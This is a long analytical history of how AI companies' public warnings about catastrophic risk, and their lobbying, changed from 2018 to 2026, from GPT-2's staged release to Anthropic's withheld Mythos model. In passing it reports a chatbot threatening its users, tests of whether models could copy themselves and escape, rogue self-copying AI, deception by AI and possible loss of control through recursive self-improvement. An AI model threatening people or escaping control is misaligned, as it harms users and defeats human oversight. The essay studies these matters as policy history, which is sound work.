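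In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less. The charter was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This was more specific than DuPont's 1974 promise to stop making CFCs if research showed a threat, but OpenAI, like DuPont, would decide for itself whether the condition had been met. Clark (2018), testifying to a House committee for OpenAI that month, described safety research more calmly,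 as the study of how to keep powerful systems predictable and interpretable.

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more weight on safety. When Anthropic announced its first $124 million of investment that May, it described large AI models as unpredictable, unreliable and opaque, a much milder warning than Altman's in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, who led the funding round, had spent years giving money to research on threats to human survival, and with backers like him, showing concern about AI did the company little commercial harm.

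The founders' early views are good evidence that they weren't inventing a danger to sell a product. But if they were worried all along, worry alone can't explain why they warned the public more loudly in some years than in others.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The first big argument over whether an AI developer's warning was caution or publicity began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that people might use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model and released a version 8 percent of its size.

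None of these harms was an extreme risk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. Its policy director, Jack Clark, later told MIT Technology Review that anyone who eventually built AGI would need examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics in the field mostly saw nothing special in GPT-2 and thought OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Another researcher, Matt Gardner, complained in a post reproduced by The Next Web that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew had. OpenAI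 had ended its announcement by saying it was hiring.

OpenAI's favoured treatment of journalists is the best evidence for the charge that its warning was a bid for publicity. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI said it wanted to start a debate about what researchers should publish, and that would also require publicity.

Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, was more interested in whether holding GPT-2 back would work. He estimated that another group could train a copy for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error, so the delay would give people a couple of months to prepare. It would keep the model from small organisations but not from a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign, which was the misuse he feared most. He couldn't decide whether OpenAI should release the model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*,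 an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, argued for release by comparing GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had done little damage because everyone knew it could fake a picture.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By August it knew of five other groups that had replicated the model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who helped replicate it, told MIT Technology Review that holding the model back slowed work on detecting fake text more than it slowed copying.

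The feared harms were possible, but there was little sign of them that year. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. It said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it couldn't know of every threat.

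Machine-written fake news arrived later, with better models. In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told senators that the monitoring company NewsGuard had found about 50 websites with bot-written content. So OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but probably several years early about when it would matter. Publishing GPT-2 immediately might have made little difference.

OpenAI also gave up very little revenue by holding GPT-2 back, since it wasn't selling language models in 2019. Caution about releasing models became good for business the next year, when OpenAI began to sell access to a larger model, GPT-3, without letting customers download it. Altman said in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that this arrangement let OpenAI stop misuse and also protected its intellectual property.

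### The peak of 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in the company, and Altman told an interviewer that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us".

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, said that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential". OpenAI wanted independent audits of new systems before release, and thought the most advanced developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increased their computing power. But it considered stopping development for good neither possible nor desirable, and argued that releasing gradually stronger models would give society time to adapt.

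The blogger Scott Alexander replied in March with a post on Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He compared OpenAI to an imaginary ExxonMobil that promised to do everything environmentalists wanted as soon as climate change became a real threat, while it went on pumping oil. He argued that each new chatbot sped up the whole field and left less time to learn how to control the dangerous systems. He also doubted that OpenAI was releasing its systems gradually. It had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4, and he thought nobody had adapted to ChatGPT yet. Still, he welcomed the commitments as something people could hold OpenAI to.

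OpenAI released GPT-4 in the middle of March 2023. A week later, Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and many others published an open letter that asked developers to stop training more powerful systems for six months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign it. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail. These companies were willing to talk about disaster, but the pause would have delayed their work by half a year.

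At the start of May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, announced that he had left Google and was worried about where the technology was going. The White House called in Altman and other chief executives that week. On 16 May Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows how hard it was even then to get an extreme risk discussed. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered optimistically about jobs and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus, who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said, without mentioning extinction, that the industry could do significant harm to the world and that "if this technology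 goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

His proposals were more definite than his fears. He wanted a new agency to license models above a certain level of capability, with the power to take a licence away. Models would have to pass safety tests, for instance of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would audit them. IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI. Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". (Two years later, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*, Altman was among the executives urging senators to take a hands-off approach.)

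Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the proposed licence was for AGI, which might take a long time to arrive, and not for what models could do at the time. But Mammoth Times' *Should AI development require a license?* described it as covering advanced technology like ChatGPT.

Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further on 22 May, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote of "existential risk" and proposed that an international authority inspect the largest AI projects, as one already does for nuclear sites. They also suggested that developers could agree to limit how much AI improved each year.

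On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories from industry included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers also signed. The heads of Microsoft and Google, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, did not. The statement didn't call for any particular policy, so people who disagreed about licences or pauses could all sign it. It was an unusually alarming thing for a group of chief executives to say about their own industry, though it committed their companies to nothing.

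The warnings became more practical over the summer of 2023. In July OpenAI said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and promised that research on controlling it would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Seven companies, including Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told senators that in two or three years AI might help many more people to make biological weapons. In September Anthropic published a policy of holding back models that became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. On 30 October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

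Governments repeated the warning at a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Ten companies agreed to work with governments on testing such models.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In his written testimony to senators in May, he had presented the nonprofit board, with its majority of independent directors, as a safeguard that kept OpenAI to its mission. The directors said he had not been candid with them, and didn't cite any dangerous model. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of those directors were gone, so in practice the board could not remove him.

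### Meta's dissent

Meta had access to the same published research as its rivals but didn't join their warnings. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had shared computer science's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, called the idea that AI threatened humanity "preposterously ridiculous". In July Meta released Llama 2, a model that almost anyone could download and adapt. A licensing system would have threatened this approach of releasing models openly, because a company can't take back a model once people have copied it.

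Meta therefore had a commercial reason to play down the danger, as OpenAI may have had one to play it up. But LeCun had dismissed such fears for years before Llama existed, which is evidence of his sincerity if Altman's old blog post is evidence of Altman's.

### Regulatory capture

In October LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture by frightening politicians into rules that would raise their rivals' costs. Critics also made the simpler charge that the warnings were advertising. Alexander quoted the writer Brian Chau, who argued that nobody believes a company that calls itself exciting, but that it can make the same point by confessing that its product might take over the world.

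One reply is that many signatories of the extinction statement had no AI company to protect. Some professors do consult for such companies, but licensing would have made academic research harder too. Their support is a good reason to think the danger was worth taking seriously, but it is weaker evidence about the motives of the executives who signed, since people can sign the same statement for moral or commercial reasons. The executives' defence was that they had held these views before they had products. That makes it unlikely that they made up the danger for gain, but business interests could still have influenced when they talked about it and which rules they asked for.

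The rules OpenAI asked for only partly fit the charge that it wanted regulation to hold back competitors. In May 2023 it proposed exempting companies and open-source projects from licences and audits if their models fell below a high threshold. This would have spared most small competitors, though it might not have spared Meta and other rivals trying to catch up. But a yearly limit on progress at the frontier would have constrained the leader first and given the others time to close the gap.

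The companies' lobbying on the European Union's AI Act is a harder test, because that law was going to pass. The European Commission had proposed the act in 2021, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Lawmakers then considered placing similar duties on general-purpose models. In September 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper sent to European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents Time magazine obtained in 2023. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the burden should fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. In May 2023, about a week after he had urged the Senate to require licences, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

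OpenAI tried to weaken those duties. A company that wanted heavy regulation to crush small rivals should have welcomed them, because few start-ups could have afforded to comply. In the autumn the strongest resistance came from Mistral, a French start-up that dismissed talk of extinction, and from the French, German and Italian governments, which preferred codes of conduct. The EU's December agreement put the strictest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so the largest developers bore most of the burden.

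OpenAI's record looks more like a preference for light rules at first and strict ones later than like regulatory capture. That preference was convenient, because the strict rules wouldn't burden the company until they took effect. But someone who sincerely thought GPT-3 was harmless and superintelligence deadly would have lobbied the same way.

### Distraction from present harms

In a March 2023 reply to the pause letter, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from harm companies were already doing. They said companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text.

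OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* described the risks of existing systems as "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and warned that applying similar standards to existing and future systems would water down the focus on future ones. Together with the company's lobbying in Europe, this suggests that OpenAI used the danger of future systems to argue for lighter treatment of the products it was selling.

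It is unclear whether the argument worked. At Altman's hearing, Marsha Blackburn asked who would pay songwriters, Amy Klobuchar asked about false polling places and dying local newspapers, and Josh Hawley asked about voter manipulation. Almost nobody pursued the risk of extinction. Outside Congress, Fortune (2023) reported that American agencies had promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection laws.

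In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news about different AI risks to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, although Hilgartner and Bosk's model of limited public attention suggests that one worry should partly displace the other. The result doesn't rule out distraction among legislators, who have less time than survey respondents and face more lobbying.

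### What changed between 2021 and 2023

ChatGPT changed competition, public attention and the evidence about AI's dangers within a few months, so the timing of developers' warnings can't show which change affected them most. In 2021 OpenAI had a small business selling access to its models, and Anthropic had no product. By the spring of 2023 both had chatbots, as did Microsoft and Google. Competition for customers may have led companies to talk more about danger, not less as one would expect, because each wanted to look more careful than its rivals or because such talk made the products sound powerful.

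Most of the new evidence was about the models' abilities. GPT-4 did well on difficult professional exams, and Microsoft's chatbot had threatened some of its users. There was less evidence about loss of control, and some of it was reassuring. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested GPT-4 before its release, found it ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. Anyone who became more worried about extinction that spring was probably reacting to how fast the models were improving.

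Politics changed at least as much. Hawley said the Senate could not have held its hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet reached the public. Officials in Washington and London now invited the companies to describe the danger and praised them for doing so, so a warning earned them goodwill and did them little immediate harm.

Changing risk estimates are the least likely of the four causes to explain the founders' warnings, judging by their public statements. Altman said nothing in 2023 that was stronger than what he had written in 2015. Hinton did change his mind, having previously thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. But he left Google before he said so at length, because he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider how doing so would affect the company.

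## Softer public statements, 2024 to mid-2026

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for licences and outside audits. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required frontier developers to accept outside evaluations and report safety incidents. It argued that the bill would hold back innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic criticised the bill, helped to reshape it, and then gave it cautious support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Elon Musk, founder of the rival developer xAI, also backed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

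OpenAI's turn against regulation began before Donald Trump won back the presidency, so his administration can't have started it. OpenAI could also say that Altman had asked for a single federal agency, not separate rules in every state, but the following spring he argued against federal approval as well.

### Altman's change of tone

At a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked Altman how harmful it would be if America required "heavy-handed" government approval for AI in advance, as he said Europe did. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to the transcript Lima-Strong published.

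Few witnesses would defend anything heavy-handed, so the question made that answer likely. Still, Altman had proposed a system of prior approval in 2023, with an agency that would license models and test them before release. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". But he said he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works".

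Altman could have turned against regulation without becoming less worried about the danger, but he also began to describe the danger differently. In January 2023 he said that the worst outcome was "lights out for all of us". In a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society adapts quickly.

Altman also became less willing to talk about AGI. In January 2025 he wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." In May, in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) described AGI as "a weakly defined term", and in August he called it "not a super-useful term". Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, connects the retreat with GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August and which disappointed people who had expected a breakthrough. Altman's May testimony came three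 months before that release, though slower progress would be a respectable reason to talk less about AGI and its dangers.

OpenAI also had to consider its contract with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion. Microsoft would lose some access to OpenAI's future technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, and it reportedly wanted that clause removed. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, suspected another motive. He told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation, and that it was smarter for companies to "just talk about AGI in private with their investors".

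OpenAI still gave some warnings. On a podcast in 2025, Altman compared AI researchers to the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who looked at what they had made and asked, "what have we done?" That November, OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic". It also asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. These quotations show that Altman had become more willing to reassure, but they can't show how much less often he warned, because they are a selection and not a systematic count like Supran and Oreskes's study of oil company documents.

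### What the other developers said

The Future of Life Institute keeps the most convenient company-by-company record of developers' statements, but it is a campaigning organisation. It published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and its October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. One of the 37 indicators in the institute's index is whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the index's seven outside reviewers share the institute's concerns.

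The quotations are more useful than the grades because readers can check them. The table below uses the institute's lists from late 2025 and July 2026.

| Developer | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei spoke of threats to "the lives of millions of people" | Amodei doubted that society was mature enough for "almost unimaginable power" |
| OpenAI | Altman expected a "manageable" transition, while the company called the risks "potentially catastrophic" | The company proposed "containment playbooks" for rogue AI systems that copy themselves |
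| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis called deception by AI "incredibly dangerous" | Hassabis said he would support a pause, if other developers joined |
| Google | Sundar Pichai said the biggest risk "could be missing out" | Pichai discussed unequal access to AI and changes to work |
| Meta | Its leaders rarely mentioned extreme risk | Alexandr Wang said people should "take superintelligence seriously" |
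| xAI | Musk expected that AI, not humans, would eventually be in charge | Musk told a jury that AI "could kill us all" |

Pichai made his remark at the February 2025 summit in Paris, a successor to the one at Bletchley Park. Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" because it had not treated the risks urgently enough. Both men knew the same published research and were addressing the same governments, so public evidence can't explain why they disagreed.

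Pichai had not signed the extinction statement in 2023, so his line is not clearly a retreat. Hassabis, who had signed it, kept warning. In October 2023 he said that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and in 2025 that it was unclear "how controllable" superintelligence would be. In its 2025 record, the Future of Life Institute noted that DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risk in interviews and that Google's did not. This looks more like a lasting difference between a research laboratory and its parent company than a change in either. Altman's public statements softened the most clearly in 2025.

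Meta seems to have moved the other way, though later. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called fears of extinction "complete B.S." in 2024. By the time he left in November 2025, Meta had put Wang in charge of its work on superintelligence. Before joining Meta, Wang had co-written a paper warning that rogue actors could use such systems to engineer bioweapons. If Meta's statements changed because people who thought the risk was higher took over, the change didn't require new evidence.

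The evidence for a change at Meta is rather thin, though. Wang gave his strongest warning before he worked there. Since joining Meta, he has said that people won't trust the company with a personal AI "if we're not doing it responsibly", which could apply to almost any product. The institute also cites Meta's new safety framework, but the institute's own rules exclude such frameworks from this part of the index. Legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were also giving companies another reason to publish them.

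Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, remained dismissive. In February 2026 he said warnings of extreme risk were often "distraction tactics" and accused large companies of using them to get rules that would shut out smaller competitors such as Mistral.

### A government hostile to AI regulation

In 2023, officials in Washington praised executives who described the dangers of AI. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, wanted to remove what it saw as barriers to AI, and supported a proposal to stop states from regulating it for ten years. At the May hearing, Cruz said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported the Biden administration's approach. Executives who had supported that approach in 2023 now had a reason to sound different. In the commentary *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guesses that Altman was representing his business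 and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

Anthropic kept warning about AI and drew criticism from the Trump administration. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in response of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

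Sacks had some basis for the charge. Anthropic had opposed the ban on state regulation and was the only major developer to support SB 53, a California law that makes leading developers disclose more about safety. Anthropic already disclosed more than most, so its support may have been a way to raise rivals' costs. But the rivals most affected were other leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, not the start-ups Sacks said he was defending. The law also applied to Anthropic, so supporting it was at least consistent with the company meaning what it said.

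Anthropic's leaders answered by stressing how much they agreed with the government. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the accusation, Amodei published a statement praising Vice President JD Vance's view that the country should encourage helpful uses of AI and limit harmful ones. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, also reports that Sacks denied targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude model for government use.

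The attack did not quiet Anthropic. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI in which he wrote, "Humanity needs to wake up." The next month Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had helped set up a rival group, Leading the Future, which had raised more than $125 million to fight what it called burdensome regulation. OpenAI said it did not fund such groups directly.

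In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The dispute was over one customer's use of an existing product, so it reveals little about how likely Anthropic thought human extinction was. It does suggest that the company would sometimes give up money and official goodwill for its principles.

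Politics made it harder for American developers to issue warnings, but only some of them softened their statements, even though all faced the same administration. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had become less hostile to regulation. It and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, an Illinois safety bill for frontier developers, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. But OpenAI had also backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over serious harm if they published safety reports, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a critical column by a writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic.

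### Rivals, customers and investors

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost. At the hearing that May, Altman said that American models were still the best but that their lead was "not a huge amount of time". He argued for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". American companies could cite competition with China as a patriotic reason to oppose rules they might have disliked anyway. Amodei, though, cited the same competition to argue for stricter controls on advanced chip sales to China.

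OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing for business customers. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". At least one senior executive therefore saw optimism as a way to compete with a company that warned more.

There is little sign that warnings hurt Anthropic's sales. Its annualised revenue grew from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $30 billion in April 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Its customers may have admired its caution, or liked the product and ignored the essays. Either way, a company could evidently warn about catastrophe and still sell a great deal of software, so the market didn't force every developer to adopt Altman's softer tone.

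The effect of fundraising is harder to work out. Goldman notes that talk of AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions, and quotes a market strategist who thought investors had come to prefer results to promises of "someday superintelligence". A company that stops promising AGI has less to warn about, because the promise and the warning both depend on the technology becoming extraordinarily powerful. If investors made Altman more modest about AGI, he may have sounded less alarmed as a side effect.

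In April 2026 Altman gained a more personal reason to want calmer language. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with firebombing his house in San Francisco and then trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Altman wrote within hours that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but he also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer replied in a column that Altman and other chief executives had spent a decade using that rhetoric themselves, and that voters had now started to believe them.

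### The retreat on job losses

Developers' warnings about unemployment followed a different course from their warnings about extreme risk. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and in June Altman said that whole categories of jobs could disappear. A year later both sounded more hopeful. In May 2026 Altman told the head of an Australian bank that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong about this."

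Amodei now stressed productivity. He argued that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent will expand to fill people's time, making them ten times as productive. That keeps everyone employed only if customers want ten times as much output. If customers want only twice as much, the employer needs one worker in five.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* notes that the change came "just in time" for OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* likewise suggests that executives were speaking partly to future shareholders, while consumers were becoming more hostile to AI.

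Altman explained that the job losses he had predicted had not appeared, and much of the evidence supported him. The Yale Budget Lab had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI. Stanford researchers found that the rise in unemployment since 2023 was mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI. Openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed rose more than 18 percent in a year, while openings overall fell 4.3 percent. But Meta had just laid off nearly 8,000 people, and several other companies had linked job cuts to AI. A former Microsoft executive told Axios that AI was becoming a convenient excuse for layoffs.

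This evidence explains Altman's change better than Amodei's. Altman said he had expected larger effects "by now", so a labour market with little disruption was evidence against his expectation. Amodei's forecast ran until about 2030, and one year without mass unemployment is weak evidence about the next four.

The timing supports the share listings as an explanation, but it isn't obvious that a listing would make an executive play down job losses. An investor who hears that Claude will do half of all junior office work may expect a very large market. Workers and the politicians they vote for are most likely to dislike the prediction, so growing public hostility may explain the change better than a wish to please shareholders. The companies faced both pressures at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

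Anthropic's public statements were also mixed. In the week of Altman's interview, its co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. If Anthropic had been determined to calm everyone before its listing, it would presumably have asked him not to say this. OpenAI and Anthropic also began to warn more about recursive self-improvement in June, with their listings still ahead, so they were not avoiding every frightening subject.

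### Weaker safety pledges

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to cross a threshold before stronger safeguards were ready. Other developers then published similar policies.

On 24 February 2026, a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous. Second, an "anti-regulatory political climate" had slowed government action. Third, Anthropic could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone. Protecting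 a model from the most capable foreign spy agencies, for example, would probably take help from the security services of the developer's own country. An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Anthropic blamed unclear evidence, politics and competition for its weaker promises. It did not say it had become less worried, and its warnings grew stronger over the same period. BP similarly went on accepting climate science after it abandoned its planned cut in oil production. A pause would hurt a firm's business more than a warning would, so competition would affect promises to pause before it affected warnings.

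According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were also unhappy at first but came to see the change more favourably. They point out that the old pledge was never absolute. Since the policy's second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy kept all existing safeguards and weakened only the company's promises about more capable models.

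Williams and Freund also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to accept enormous costs or stop work. Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, but it can carry on even if it calls that risk unacceptable. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the change reduced *L*, the loss from giving a warning. It may therefore make Anthropic's warnings franker, but it also makes them less convincing, because a report, unlike a pause, is not a costly signal. In April, Anthropic (2026) added a line clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought fit.

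In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own. OpenAI's policy let it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors did. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined such policies across the industry. Williams and Freund noted that many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and feared that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. The reviewers wanted the pledges restored, but that would be difficult if each company believes the others would keep going.

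Developers were also becoming more secretive. Their average score on a Stanford transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and the most capable models were the least transparent. Voluntary disclosure was not spreading from the safest company to the rest. Grossman's and Milgrom's models predict that it would if outsiders could check every claim.

### The model Anthropic withheld

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after it gave up its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would not release its most capable model to the public. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown security flaws in software and write programs to exploit them without human guidance. It had found thousands of such flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and web browser, at a cost that could be under $50 per attempt. Anthropic wrote that it made the decision, which no regulator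 had required, because of this large increase in ability. It also chose to give more than 40 organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic's own policy, it seems, hadn't either. Williams and Freund noticed that the February version no longer mentioned cyber operations, perhaps because the company thought such operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In this case the company was more cautious than its written pledge, which was therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic would do.

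The announcement resembled OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, which many researchers had called a publicity stunt. But outsiders could check much more of Anthropic's claim, because a software maker can confirm whether a reported security flaw exists. The partners that Anthropic (2026) listed included Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products and had little reason to help a rival exaggerate. The software developer Simon Willison, who did not get access, thought the risks "really are credible" and the delay a reasonable trade-off (Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

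Withholding the model cost Anthropic sales, so the decision is better evidence of concern than an essay. But the company may have had other reasons. Dresser said in her April memo that Anthropic had failed to buy enough computing power, and a company short of it gives up less by limiting access to an expensive model. Dresser worked for a competitor, but Anthropic did sign a large deal for more data centre capacity at about that time. Anthropic would also have faced lawsuits and public anger if criminals had used Mythos to shut down a hospital.

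The danger in this case was hacking, which officials were more willing to discuss than extinction. Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly questioned technology executives about the security of AI models before the announcement, and administration officials urged banks to test Mythos. Six months earlier, Sacks had accused the same company of fear-mongering. This warning about a specific danger, with flaws that software makers could confirm themselves, got a much better reception than Clark's essay.

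Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to offer models of this kind widely once it could block their most dangerous uses. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards. Within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

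## The return of extreme warnings, June to December 2026

In June, the same month the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, Anthropic and OpenAI each asked for a way to slow down the whole field. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report arguing that recursive self-improvement might be close and that people could lose control of AI as a result. The company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). On 8 June Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects and make joint action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

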